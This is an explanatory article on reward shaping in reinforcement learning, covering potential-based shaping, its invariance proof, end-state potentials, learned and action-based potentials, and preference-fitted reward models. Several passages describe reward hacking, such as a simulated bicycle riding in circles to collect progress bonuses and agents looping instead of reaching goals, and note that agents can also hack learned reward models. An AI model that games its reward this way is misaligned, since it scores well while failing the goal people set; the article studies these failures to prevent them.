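# Reward shaping that combines human prior knowledge with learned reward functions

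## What a shaping reward is and what it is combined with

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much as possible of a numerical signal, the reward. Reward shaping adds extra rewards during training to make the agent learn faster. People usually write these extra rewards themselves, based on what they know about the task. For example, a delivery robot might get a small reward for every metre it moves closer to the right door and a small penalty for every wall it hits. Such designed rewards often contain mistakes, and an agent that maximises a wrong reward can learn behaviour nobody wanted. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to combine the designed reward with a second component, which either measures the goal directly or comes from data, so that the agent benefits from human knowledge but is harmed less by the mistakes.

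### States, policies and values

In *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, Murphy (2025) works through a small task set in a column of five cells. The agent starts in one of the three middle cells and moves up or down at each step. The episode (one attempt at the task) ends when the agent enters the top or bottom cell. Entering the bottom cell gives a reward of 1, and every other step gives 0.

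The state is the situation the agent is in, here the cell it occupies, and an action is one of the moves open to it. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The return is the sum of the rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the discount factor. The value of a state under a policy is the agent's expected return when it starts in that state and follows the policy. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state. The states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, reward and γ together make up a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of such a task.

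With γ = 0.9 and the best policy, which is always to move down, the three middle cells have values of 1, 0.9 and 0.81, counting away from the goal. In the middle cell, moving down is worth 0.9. Moving up first is worth 0.9 × 0.81, or about 0.73, because the agent has to come back. If γ is 1, both moves in the middle cell are worth 1, so the values don't favor the shorter route. If γ is 0, only the last step has any value, so an agent further up the column can't use the values to choose a move.

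### Why a reward at the end makes learning slow

Those values describe an agent that has finished learning. A new agent has no such estimates and must find the reward by accident before it can form any. It does this quickly in a column of five cells. On a grid of 20 by 20 cells with the goal in the far corner, the shortest route is nearly forty moves long, and an agent moving at random gets zero reward for many moves before it reaches the goal. Murphy calls a reward sparse when it is zero for almost all states and actions. Such a reward can be hard to learn from even if it is correct.

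Randløv (1998) described a further difficulty in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?*, a Danish magazine article about training an agent to balance a simulated bicycle. If the agent turns the handlebars slightly one way, then the other, then back, and the bicycle falls over, the penalty arrives only after the whole sequence, so it is very hard to tell which turns caused the fall and which helped. The agent received no signal except this penalty, and it needed about 500 falls on average before it could balance for 1,000 seconds. In the first 151 attempts of one run, the longest ride was seven metres. Falls are at least frequent, whereas a distant goal gives the agent no signal until it first reaches that goal.

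A designed reward fills the gap with knowledge that people already have, often about the distance to the goal. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) used a grid where an attempted move succeeded 80% of the time and otherwise went in a random direction. They therefore estimated the number of steps left as the number of cells to the goal divided by 0.8, and rewarded the agent as that estimate fell. Designers can also use knowledge of subgoals. In a second grid, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. There, they rewarded the agent as a rough estimate of the work left fell, based on how many of the five stages it had completed.

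A shaping reward can also be a penalty. *Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, a 2002 conference paper on simulated two-legged walking, defines shaping as a positive or negative increment to the task's own rewards. In most of this work, people fix the extra reward in advance as a formula. In *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) point out that a person can also watch the agent and give rewards live, so the designer doesn't need to foresee every state the agent might reach, but that this takes a lot of human time.

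### From Skinner's rats to a bicycle that went in circles

The word "shaping" comes from animal training. In the 1930s, the psychologist B. F. Skinner found that a rat learns to press a lever much sooner if the trainer rewards any movement towards it, instead of waiting for the rat to press it unprompted. Robotics researchers adopted the idea in the 1990s. According to *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015), Matarić treated shaping as designing a richer reward function, and Dorigo and Colombetti used it on a real robot to turn an expert's instructions into reward while the robot worked.

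Reinforcement learning took the idea of shaping from animal training, but a fixed shaping reward doesn't demand more as the learner improves, as an animal trainer does. Once a rat reliably turns towards the lever, the trainer stops rewarding it for turning alone. With a fixed shaping reward, the agent earns as much for the first step on its thousandth attempt as it did on its first.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) moved on from balancing a bicycle to the harder task of balancing and riding to a particular place. In their first experiments, they gave the agent a bonus for getting closer to the goal, with no matching penalty for getting further from it. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting the bonus whenever it approached the goal and riding away again without being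 punished.

Klassen (2016) gives a numerical example in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. An agent rides a bicycle along a row of positions leading to a goal. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 100, each step gives −1, and there is no discounting. To encourage progress, the designer adds 3 for each step towards the goal. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back still gives −1, so going forward and back again gives a total of 1, compared with −2 under the original reward. Since the agent can repeat this detour forever, riding on to the goal is never the better choice. If the designer also subtracted 3 for each step back, the detour would again total −2 and the agent would gain nothing by repeating it.

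Harutyunyan and colleagues reproduced the problem on a 20 by 20 grid. They gave the agent a bonus of 1 for every move right or down, the two directions that lead to the goal, and ended each episode at the goal or after 10,000 steps. In 50 runs of 100 episodes each, the agent with the plain bonus got worse with time as it learned to follow the loop instead of heading for the goal.

The true objective is what people want, in this case for the agent to reach the goal, and a proxy reward is any reward that stands in for it. A reward is misspecified when the best policy for the reward is not the best for the true objective. Reward hacking is behaviour that scores higher on the proxy while doing worse on the true objective. Misspecification is present before training starts, but hacking begins only once the agent has learned enough to exploit it. On the grid, the reward was as wrong in the first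 episode as in the hundredth, but the harm grew as the agent improved.

A misspecified reward can also do little harm. Harutyunyan and colleagues tried a similar bonus on the cart-pole task, in which a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright on it. The agent earned the bonus for pushing the cart in the direction the pole leaned. Holding the pole still earned no bonus, so the ideal behaviour no longer earned the most reward. Even so, the agent did not fail as badly as on the grid, because a loop that keeps the pole up for as long as possible is close to the task's goal.

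### Learning a reward from comparisons

For many goals, nobody can write a test of success, but people can say which of two attempts is better. Records of these choices are called preference data, and a reward model is a function, usually a neural network, that researchers fit to that data.

The usual link between the choices and the reward is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out, each item has a hidden strength p greater than zero, and a judge prefers item 1 to item 2 with probability p₁/(p₁ + p₂). Writing each strength as p = e^R, where R is the total reward the model assigns to a behaviour, turns this into

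P(1 preferred to 2) = σ(R₁ − R₂), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Suppose the reward model gives one behaviour a total of 2 and another a total of 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a judge will choose the first behaviour about 73 times in 100. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the judge's recorded choice, which is the standard form given in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026). The loss is 0.31 if the judge chose the first behaviour and 1.31 if the judge chose the second. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss. If 73 of 100 judges choose the first behaviour, the average loss for that pair is lowest when the two totals differ by about 1.

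Only the difference between the two behaviours' total rewards affects how well they fit the data. Totals of 12 and 11 fit exactly as well as 2 and 1, so comparisons alone can show that one behaviour is better than another, but not whether either is good. The size of the difference comes from disagreement among the judges. If all 100 judges choose the first behaviour, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, so the data put no upper limit on the difference.

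The choices are also human judgements rather than facts about the goal. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that people make them under instructions, time pressure and possible ambiguity, and that a judge may reward a confident answer that is wrong. A reward model is therefore one more proxy reward, which may be misspecified in its own way and which an agent can also hack.

### Ways to combine a designed reward with something else

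The simplest combination adds the designed reward to the task reward, the signal that measures the goal itself. Randløv and Alstrøm did this in their first experiments, and it remains common. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a 2023 study of a simulated running humanoid, most successful applications of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on direct shaping terms with no guarantee about their effect on the final policy. Four other approaches are more careful. In the formulas, r is the task reward and F is the designed reward when it serves as a shaping reward.

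1. Add it in a restricted form. The agent trains on r + F, but F has to be the discounted change in a potential function Φ, a number assigned to each state that says how promising it is: F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where s is the state before the step and s′ the state after it. Ng and colleagues proved that a shaping reward of this form leaves the set of best policies unchanged. The second component is the task reward, and the guarantee is worth only as much as the task reward is.

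2. Weight it by its effect on the task reward. The agent trains on r + zF, where z is a learned weight that can differ from one state and action to another. Murphy describes a version by Hu and colleagues (2020) that uses bilevel optimisation, meaning two nested problems: the inner one trains a policy on the weighted reward, and the outer one adjusts z according to how well that policy does on r alone. This too needs a task reward, and one that the agent reaches often enough to show which weights are helping.

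3. Correct it from human judgements. The designed reward stays as a first draft, and a learned correction term, fitted to preference data with the Bradley–Terry formula, repairs it where people disagree with its ranking. No task reward is necessary, but people have to supply the comparisons, and their errors go into the correction.

4. Constrain the result. The reward keeps its faults, and the training procedure limits how far the agent can exploit them, for instance by holding the new policy close to a reference policy or by requiring it to do at least as well as that policy. A reference policy is a known policy, usually imperfect, whose behaviour people already find acceptable. Without one, this approach has nothing to hold on to.

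The alternative to all four is to train on the outcome alone, without a designed reward. This removes both the designer's mistakes and the designer's knowledge, and it works only if the agent succeeds often enough on its own to learn.

These approaches differ in whether they add to a reward or replace it, which determines what can count as an error. When a designer adds F to r, the agent trains on the sum, but people still judge it by r. If the bicycle circles, its score on r shows the fault. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reserves the term "reward shaping" for this additive case. In replacement, the agent trains on a substitute, such as a reward model or a reward program written by a language model, with no separate task reward in the signal. Asking whether the best policy has stayed the same is then meaningless unless someone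 explicitly links the substitute to the original task, and the check has to come from outside the training signal, through human judgement or a held-out test.

The same learned reward model can be a replacement, if it supplies the whole reward, or a shaping reward, if it is added to a task reward. Restricting and weighting are both forms of addition. Correction usually produces a replacement, because people mostly use it when no usable task reward exists. A constraint can be used with either a replacement or a shaping reward.

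## The view that shaping must leave the best policy unchanged

On this view, human knowledge may guide an agent's search but must not change its goal. For example, a designer who knows the route may reward a delivery robot for approaching the right door, but the goal must remain delivering the parcel. A shaping reward is therefore acceptable only if it has policy invariance, meaning that the best policies are the same with it as without it.

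The main argument for this rule is that a test of success is usually more reliable than a hint about how to succeed. It is easy to check whether a parcel has arrived, but a hint has to hold in every situation the agent might meet, including ones the designer never thought of. The designer also has to get the size of each bonus right. *Shaping* (Parr, 2024), a set of lecture slides, gives the example of a robot footballer that is rewarded for scoring and also for getting the ball. If the rewards for touching the ball add up to more than a goal is worth, the robot "vibrates" against the ball and never tries to score. A smaller bonus might fix this, but how small it must be depends on how hard it is to score and how often the robot can touch the ball, which the designer may not know before training.

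A policy-invariant shaping reward never changes which policy is best, however large the bonus. This limits the damage from a terrible hint, although, as Parr says, the hint can still slow learning and waste the agent's exploration. Designers can therefore try rough ideas about the route without first proving them right.

### The theorem and its proof

Ng and colleagues proved that potential-based shaping, in which F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), is policy-invariant in every environment, meaning that a policy is optimal for r + F exactly when it is optimal for r alone. For a task that goes on forever, this holds for any r, any transition probabilities and any Φ whose values stay within fixed limits (a bounded Φ). The guarantee holds however poor a guide to the goal Φ is. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), which uses an image-reading model to supply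 the potentials, relies on this.

The proof adds up the shaping rewards along a path, with the usual discounting. Over the first three steps the sum is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount, so only the two ends remain. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. After n steps it comes to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If the task never ends, γⁿ shrinks towards zero and takes the bounded Φ(sₙ) with it. The return with shaping, G′, is therefore

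G′ = G − Φ(s₀).

The agent is in s₀ before it takes any action, so it can't influence Φ(s₀). Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy by the same amount, and the better of any two policies stays better by the same margin. The designer doesn't need to know the transition probabilities, because the sum is the same along every path, however likely that path is.

*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) works out the physics analogy behind the term "potential". The energy a cyclist needs to get up a hill against gravity depends only on the heights of the start and finish, so a cyclist who returns to the start has gained no height. A plain bonus for progress is like rewarding the cyclist for every metre climbed and deducting nothing for the descent.

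The result also holds for single actions. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and follows the best policy afterwards. Klassen subtracts Φ(s) from both sides of the equation that defines Q and finds that the action values with shaping are Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) does not depend on the action, shaping does not change which action is best in each state. The same identity holds for the values of any other policy, so a policy whose return is 0.05 below the best possible with shaping is also 0.05 below it without shaping. This is as useful as the statement about optimal policies, because training seldom reaches an exactly optimal one.

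A similar result had appeared in operations research about 25 years earlier. In *Bounds and Transformations for Discounted Finite Markov Decision Chains*, Porteus (1975) studied ways to convert a decision process into an equivalent one that may be easier to solve. According to *Reward Shaping*, lecture notes from 2025, Porteus called this the transformation method, and Ng and colleagues re-established the result and added a partial converse. Porteus wanted to speed up calculations on a process whose probabilities were already known. In reinforcement learning, the same algebra ensures that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged for an agent that has to learn about the process by acting in it.

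### A corridor with four cells

For example, an agent starts in cell 0 of a corridor with cells numbered 0 to 3. It can move left or right, but moving left in cell 0 leaves it there. Reaching cell 3 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. With γ = 0.9, the shortest route takes three steps and has a return of 0.9² × 1 = 0.81.

Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 0.5 for each step to the right. The direct route now has a return of 0.5 + 0.45 + 0.81 × 1.5, or about 2.17. An agent that steps between cells 0 and 1 forever collects the bonus on every other step, for a return of 0.5/(1 − 0.81), or about 2.63. The highest return, about 2.87, comes from walking to cell 2, one cell short of the goal, and then stepping back and forth between cells 1 and 2 forever. An agent that maximizes return therefore never reaches the goal.

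The designer could instead express the same knowledge as potentials of 0 for cell 0, 0.5 for cell 1, 1 for cell 2, and 0 for cell 3, where the episode ends.

| Step | Plain bonus | Potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 → 1 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 1 → 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 1 → 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 2 → 1 | 0 | −0.55 |
| 2 → 3 | 0.5 | −1 |

Going from cell 0 to cell 1 and back gives 0.45 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0, so repeating the loop forever is worth 0. The direct route is worth 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.81 × (1 − 1) = 0.81, the same as without shaping, because the potential of the starting cell is 0.

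The agent gets nothing for entering the goal on the last step because shaping has moved the reward to earlier steps. By the time the agent stands in cell 2, it has already collected 0.81. It keeps all of that if it steps into the goal but loses some if it turns back. Single steps in a loop can earn a large shaping reward, but telescoping prevents a policy from raising its total return by looping. People sometimes say that a loop generates no shaping reward, which is too strong, as Bahrpeyma points out.

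Parr notes that practitioners sometimes leave out the factor γ in the formula. Without it, the guarantee fails when the discount factor is below 1. For example, if the corridor's potentials are multiplied by ten, to 0, 5, 10 and 0, and the shaping reward is the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s), the loop between cells 0 and 1 gives alternating rewards of 5 and −5. Each loss comes one step after the matching gain and is discounted more, so the loop is worth about 2.63. This is more than the direct route, which is worth 5 + 4.5 − 0.81 × 9 = 2.21. With γ back in the formula, the loop is worth 0 and the direct route 0.81, however large the potentials are.

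### Why the end state needs a potential of zero

The proof relied on γⁿΦ(sₙ) going to zero in a task that never ends. Most training takes place in episodes that end, so this term stays in the sum. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows how this can change the best policy. An agent in a state with a potential of 0 chooses between two end states. One gives a task reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, and the other gives a task reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With shaping, the first gives a total reward of 1000γ and the second gives 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the first whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. At γ = 0.9, the totals are 900 and 109.

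The formula for F is correct on every step in this example, but the agent can choose which end state it reaches, and that choice affects its total shaping reward. Setting Φ to zero at every end state removes this effect. The last step then has a shaping reward of −Φ(s), which cancels what the agent gained by moving to a high potential or lost by moving to a low one.

Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the last step instead. This doesn't work, because the sum of the shaping rewards then includes the potential of the second-to-last state. An agent could still prefer the wrong end state because the state just before it has a high potential.

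The same care is needed when a time limit ends an episode. If the corridor's potentials are doubled to 0, 1, 2 and 0 and each episode stops after four steps, an agent that steps back and forth and is in cell 2 at the end keeps 0.9⁴ × 2, or about 1.31. This is more than the 0.81 for reaching the goal. Grześ therefore requires the potential to be zero in whatever state an episode stops, though that state can have its usual potential in episodes that pass through it.

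The error from ignoring this is small when episodes are long. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026), a study of navigation with a limited view, limits episodes to 324 steps and bounds the leftover term by γ³²⁴ times the largest potential. With γ = 0.99, the bound would be about 4% of the largest potential.

The rule has one exception. Grześ shows that in a task without discounting that is certain to end, all end states can share any constant potential, because the potential left over at the end is the same whatever the agent does. With discounting, a nonzero constant can change the best policy, because its discounted value depends on when the agent finishes.

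With several agents, the wrong potential on an end state can create a new Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies where no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. Grześ considers a two-step game in which two agents can end up with a reward of 10, 9 or −10. Without shaping, the game has equilibria that lead to 10 and to 9, but none that leads to −10. A large enough potential on the −10 state adds an equilibrium in which both agents go there.

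Shaping can create odd incentives even when end states correctly have a potential of zero. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, one potential is the negative of the straight-line distance to the goal, divided by the starting distance. All other states have negative potentials, so stepping into any end state, including a lava pit, earns a positive shaping reward. Halfway to the goal, the best step forward earns at most 0.12, while stepping into the lava earns 0.5. Over a whole episode, dying and reaching the goal earn the same discounted shaping total of 1. Only the task reward separates them, and an agent that has never reached the goal has not experienced that difference.

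The designer can change this by adding a constant c to the potential of every state except the end states. This lowers the reward for a step that ends the episode by c and the reward for every other step by c(1 − γ). With c = 1, the step into the lava halfway to the goal earns −0.5 instead of 0.5. The optimal policy stays the same, but the agent gets very different guidance early in training.

### What the necessity claim does and does not cover

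The theorem also has a converse. Ng and colleagues describe the potential-based form as necessary for invariance, in the sense that any other added reward may lead to suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made" about the task. This means that any shaping reward of another form changes the best policy in some environment, but not necessarily in all of them.

Reducing the plain bonus for stepping right in the corridor from 0.5 to 0.2 makes the direct route worth 1.35 and the best loop 1.15, so the agent still goes to the goal, although the bonus is not potential-based. If the goal reward is also halved to 0.5, the direct route falls to 0.95 while the best loop is still worth 1.15, and the same bonus makes the agent loop. A designer therefore needs to know the corridor and the goal reward exactly to be sure that the bonus is safe.

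The original proof assumed that the designer knows nothing about how the environment works, so a step might lead from any state to any other. Real designers usually know more. In a grid, for example, they know that the agent can't jump across the room, even if they don't know where the walls are. The proof leaves open whether such partial knowledge makes other forms of shaping safe.

Jenner and colleagues prove that partial knowledge of the environment often does not widen the choice of safe shaping rewards. They describe partial knowledge as a list of the steps that might be possible, and require the shaping reward to preserve the optimal policies in every environment that uses only steps on the list. They show that only shaping rewards based on bounded potentials meet this requirement, provided that whenever a state has two possible next states, the list allows for an environment in which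 the agent can choose between them by its actions. A designer who knows that the task is a grid but is unsure about the walls is therefore still limited to potential-based shaping, as in the 1999 result.

If the designer knows the task completely, a wider range of shaping rewards will leave the best policy unchanged. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) characterises all the reward changes that preserve the optimal policies in one given task, and potential-based shaping accounts for only some of them. Grześ gives a simple case: if the expected shaping reward is the same constant for every action in every state, it cannot change the best policy. To use this, however, the designer has to fit the shaping reward to the transition probabilities. In general, checking that an arbitrary bonus leaves the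 best actions best requires some knowledge of those actions, which nobody has yet when the agent is being trained.

The rewards that language models write in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) are not guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged, because they omit the discount correction and may include penalties for standing still. A bonus given on every step is riskier than a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone, because it can favour longer episodes and make the agent put off finishing. A one-time bonus can't build up, but it can still change which route is best, for example when the milestone lies off the shortest path.

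The necessity result is therefore an argument for potentials when the designer doesn't know the environment well or wants to reuse a shaping reward in several environments. It is a much weaker argument against a small bonus in a task the designer has measured.

### Choosing a potential

The best policy is the same whatever potential the designer chooses, so the choice affects only how fast the agent learns. Klassen points out that the ideal potential is the optimal value of each state. In the corridor these values are 0.81, 0.9 and 1, with 0 at the end. With these potentials, every step towards the goal, including the last, has a total reward of 0, and every step in the wrong direction has a negative one. Stepping back from cell 1 to cell 0, for instance, gives 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9, or about −0.17. The agent can therefore find the best policy by looking one step ahead.

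Nobody has the optimal values before training, or there would be no need to train. But people can often estimate them, and this was the idea behind the grid experiments of Ng and colleagues. Each step cost 1 and there was no discounting, so the optimal value of a cell was minus the expected number of steps to the goal. They therefore used their estimate of the steps left, with a minus sign, as the potential:

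Φ₀(s) = −(number of cells to the goal)/0.8.

A cell eight moves from the goal has a potential of −10, and a cell seven moves away has −8.75. A move closer therefore gives a shaping reward of 1.25 and a step penalty of 1, for a total reward of 0.25, while a move away gives a total of −2.25. The agent gets an informative signal on its first step.

They also tried half of this potential, 0.5Φ₀, to see whether a poor estimate would still help. The agent learned fastest with the full estimate, more slowly with half of it, and most slowly without shaping. Although 0.5Φ₀ understates the distance to the goal, it still favors moves toward the goal, since a move closer gives a total of −0.375 and a move away gives −1.625.

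In the grid with four flags, where distance to the goal is a poor guide, the potential was

Φ₀(s) = −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5,

where n is the number of flags the agent has collected and t is an estimate of the number of steps the task takes. The 0.5 places the agent halfway through its current stage. The potential rises from −0.9t at the start to −0.1t after the fourth flag, so with t = 50 each flag earns a shaping reward of 10. Between flags the potential doesn't change, and the agent gets no guidance. A more finely tuned potential, Φ₁, helped more than this rough one, and both helped compared with no shaping. For this to work, the state has to include which flags the agent has already collected. Otherwise the designer couldn't write the potential as a function of the state.

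The experiments used small grids, and the designers knew the probability that a move would succeed. A good estimate of the value sped up learning, and so did an estimate that was off by a factor of two. The experiments didn't test a potential that steers the agent in the wrong direction.

### Shaping as a head start for the value table

What such a potential does to a learner became clearer when Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that it has the same effect as a different set of starting values. Many reinforcement learning algorithms keep a table with an estimate of Q(s, a) for every state and action. One of the best known, Q-learning, updates an entry after each step by the rule

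new value = old value + α × (reward + γ × best value in the next state − old value),

where α, the learning rate, sets how far each step moves the estimate. Wiewiora compared an agent that gets the shaping reward and starts with some table, such as all zeros, with an agent that gets no shaping reward but starts with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s.

In the corridor, the shaped agent's table starts with all values at zero. Its first step, from cell 0 to cell 1, has a shaping reward of 0.45, so the term in brackets is 0.45 + 0 − 0 = 0.45. The other agent gets no reward for this step, but its table already has a value of 0.5 for cell 1, so its term is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45. On the step from cell 1 to cell 2, both terms are 0.4. Wiewiora proves by induction that the updates stay equal as long as both agents have the same experiences, so the two tables continue to differ by exactly Φ(s).

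For the agents to behave alike as well, they must choose actions according to the differences between the values in a state, not their absolute size. The most common rules do this. They include always taking the action with the highest value, taking it except for an occasional random move, and choosing with probabilities that depend on the exponentials of the values (the softmax rule). The result extends to Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning that updates towards the value of the action the agent actually takes next, and to other methods that learn from the difference between successive estimates. Bahrpeyma warns against assuming that it holds for neural networks. Changing a network's weights can alter its estimates for many states at once, whereas changing an entry in a table affects only that entry.

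Wiewiora's result makes the invariance theorem less surprising. Q-learning with a suitably decreasing learning rate reaches the correct values from any initial values, provided that the agent keeps trying every action in every state. A potential is an initial guess about these values, and experience eventually overwrites it. People who hold this section's view want human knowledge to work in roughly this way. Wiewiora's result also gives another reason to set the potential to zero at the end state, since these algorithms fix that state's value at zero and an initial guess cannot apply there.

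The equivalence also means that a poorly chosen potential can slow learning, because it acts as a poor set of starting values. According to research that Wiewiora cites, when an agent's starting values are below the correct ones, the time it takes to first find the goal may grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. In an environment without chance, if the starting values are too high, this time grows at most polynomially, which is far slower. The guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged does not limit how long the agent takes to find that policy.

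For an agent that stores its values in a table, Wiewiora advises setting the starting values to Φ and leaving the reward unchanged. Shaping may still be useful when the states are continuous, such as the angle and speed of a bicycle, because there is no table of starting values to set.

### Advice about actions

A potential over states can tell the agent that a place is promising, but people often know something more specific, such as which way to steer. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, extended the method to potentials Φ(s, a) that depend on the action as well. They proposed two versions. Look-ahead advice compares the agent's present choice with its next one:

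F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a),

where a′ is the action the agent takes in s′. Look-back advice compares the present choice with the previous one.

The look-ahead sum still telescopes, but it leaves −Φ(s₀, a₀), which depends on the agent's choice of a₀. The action values with shaping are Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a), so the amount subtracted depends on the action. In cell 1 of the corridor, the correct values are 0.9 for going right and 0.73 for going left. Suppose the designer advises the agent to go right by setting Φ to 0.5 for that action and 0 for the other. The learned values are then 0.4 for right and 0.73 for left, so an agent that picks the higher value goes left, against the designer's advice.

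The fix is to add Φ(s, a) back when the agent chooses an action. This restores 0.9 and 0.73. It also biases the agent towards the advised action early in training, while the learned values are still near zero. Bahrpeyma makes the general point that advice about actions is sound only if it changes how the agent selects actions, not just the reward. Advising on actions lets the designer be more specific, but requires changing the learning algorithm as well as the reward.

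Further extensions allow potentials that change or that the agent learns during training, and need conditions of their own.

### When the task reward is wrong

All of these guarantees are relative to r. If r ranks a bad policy above a good one, potential-based shaping preserves that ranking.

Suppose there is broken glass in cell 1 of the corridor, and people would rather the robot stayed in cell 0 than drove through it. The task reward doesn't account for the glass, so a designer gives cell 1 a potential of −5 and every other cell a potential of 0. The robot then receives a shaping reward of 0.9 × (−5) = −4.5 for entering cell 1. On the next step it receives 5 for moving to cell 2, which is worth 4.5 after discounting. The two cancel, so the direct route is still worth 0.81 and the best policy is still to drive over the glass. A plain penalty of 5 for entering cell 1 would make the route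 worth −4.19 and staying put worth 0. This breaks policy invariance by making it best to stay in cell 0, which is the behaviour people want.

Invariance therefore keeps a bad hint from changing the goal, but it also prevents hints from correcting a flawed task reward. A defender of invariance can reply that the glass belongs in r, where people can see it and argue about it, and that a shaping reward is the wrong place to change the goal. That is a good reply if the designer knows what is missing and can write it down as a task reward. It helps less when r is a reward model fitted to human judgements, because nobody has listed the model's errors. Potential-based shaping would then help the agent find the best policy under that model faster, even if the policy is best only because the model is mistaken.

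## Learning a shaping reward while keeping the best policy unchanged

If any bounded potential leaves the best policy unchanged, the potential can come from data, a person's advice or the agent's own experience instead of being written by hand. But the theorem of Ng and colleagues assumes that the potential is fixed before training, whereas a learned potential changes while the agent is using it.

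### Potentials that change during training

Devlin and Kudenko (2012) extended the theorem to changing potentials. As Bahrpeyma sets out their result, the shaping reward for step k is

F = γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s),

where Φₖ is the version of the potential in force when the agent leaves s, and Φₖ₊₁ is the version in force when it arrives in s′. When the agent later leaves s′, it loses Φₖ₊₁(s′), which is exactly the number it received on arrival. The sum therefore still telescopes, and shaping changes every policy's return by −Φ₀(s₀).

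In the corridor with γ = 0.9, suppose training raises the potential of cell 1 from 0.5 to 0.6 just as the agent arrives there from cell 0. The agent receives 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. On the next step it loses 0.6, which is worth 0.54 after discounting, so the two cancel. If training then raised the potential to 0.8 and the agent lost that amount on leaving, the discounted loss would be 0.72. Passing through cell 1 would reduce the agent's return by 0.18, for reasons unrelated to the task.

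The result holds only if the environment and the task reward stay the same and both potentials are known when the step happens. In a task that never ends, the potentials must stay within fixed limits throughout training. In a task that ends, the end state needs a fixed potential, normally zero. Devlin and Kudenko also showed that a changing potential, unlike a fixed one, is not equivalent to a set of starting values.

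Bahrpeyma warns that many learned potentials depend on the agent's network weights or stored experience. The guarantee then holds only for an enormous process whose state includes those quantities, so it doesn't ensure that the best policies for the original task are unchanged. A potential that depends only on time avoids this problem, because time can be treated as part of the state.

### Turning any advice into a potential

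People often find it easier to reward an action than to rate every state. Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015), whose grid experiment showed the harm a plain bonus can do, wanted to accept such advice in any form and convert it into a potential automatically. Let A(s, a) be the reward an adviser gives for action a in state s. Their method learns a potential by the update

new Φ(s, a) = old Φ(s, a) + β × (−A(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′) − old Φ(s, a)),

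where β is a learning rate. This is the usual rule for learning action values, with the advice as the reward and its sign reversed. Once the potential settles, the term in brackets averages zero, so γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) equals A(s, a) on average. The shaping reward has the potential-based form and also reproduces the advice.

That combination doesn't guarantee the same best policy, because the agent ends up training on r + A, the plain bonus that can change it. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that the shaped action values differ from the true ones only by the initial potential Φ₀(s, a), so starting Φ at zero would remove the bias. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020), which Harutyunyan co-authored, shows the flaw in this argument. From any time t onwards, the remaining shaping rewards sum to −Φₜ(s, a), where Φₜ is the current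 potential, so Φ₀ is the right correction only for the agent's first action. After that, the bias depends on the action and can change which one looks best.

They tested this on a two-by-two grid with γ = 0.3, a reward of 1 at the goal, and an adviser who gave 1 for every move away from the goal. For an agent next to the goal, entering it is worth 1. Stepping away and back forever earns the adviser's reward on every other step, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.09), or about 1.10. Over 50 runs, agents using the 2015 method did not converge to the best policy, and more exploration didn't help.

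The obvious fix is to add the current Φₜ(s, a) back when the agent chooses an action. This worked with the bad adviser, but with a good adviser the agent learned more slowly than it did with no advice. Behboudian and colleagues explain that positive advice makes the potential more and more negative. The value the agent adds back is therefore more negative than the one that shaped its earlier rewards, and the difference makes the agent less likely to choose the actions the adviser recommended.

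Their own remedy leaves the reward alone. The agent learns Q from the task reward and Φ from the advice, separately, and picks the action with the highest

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a).

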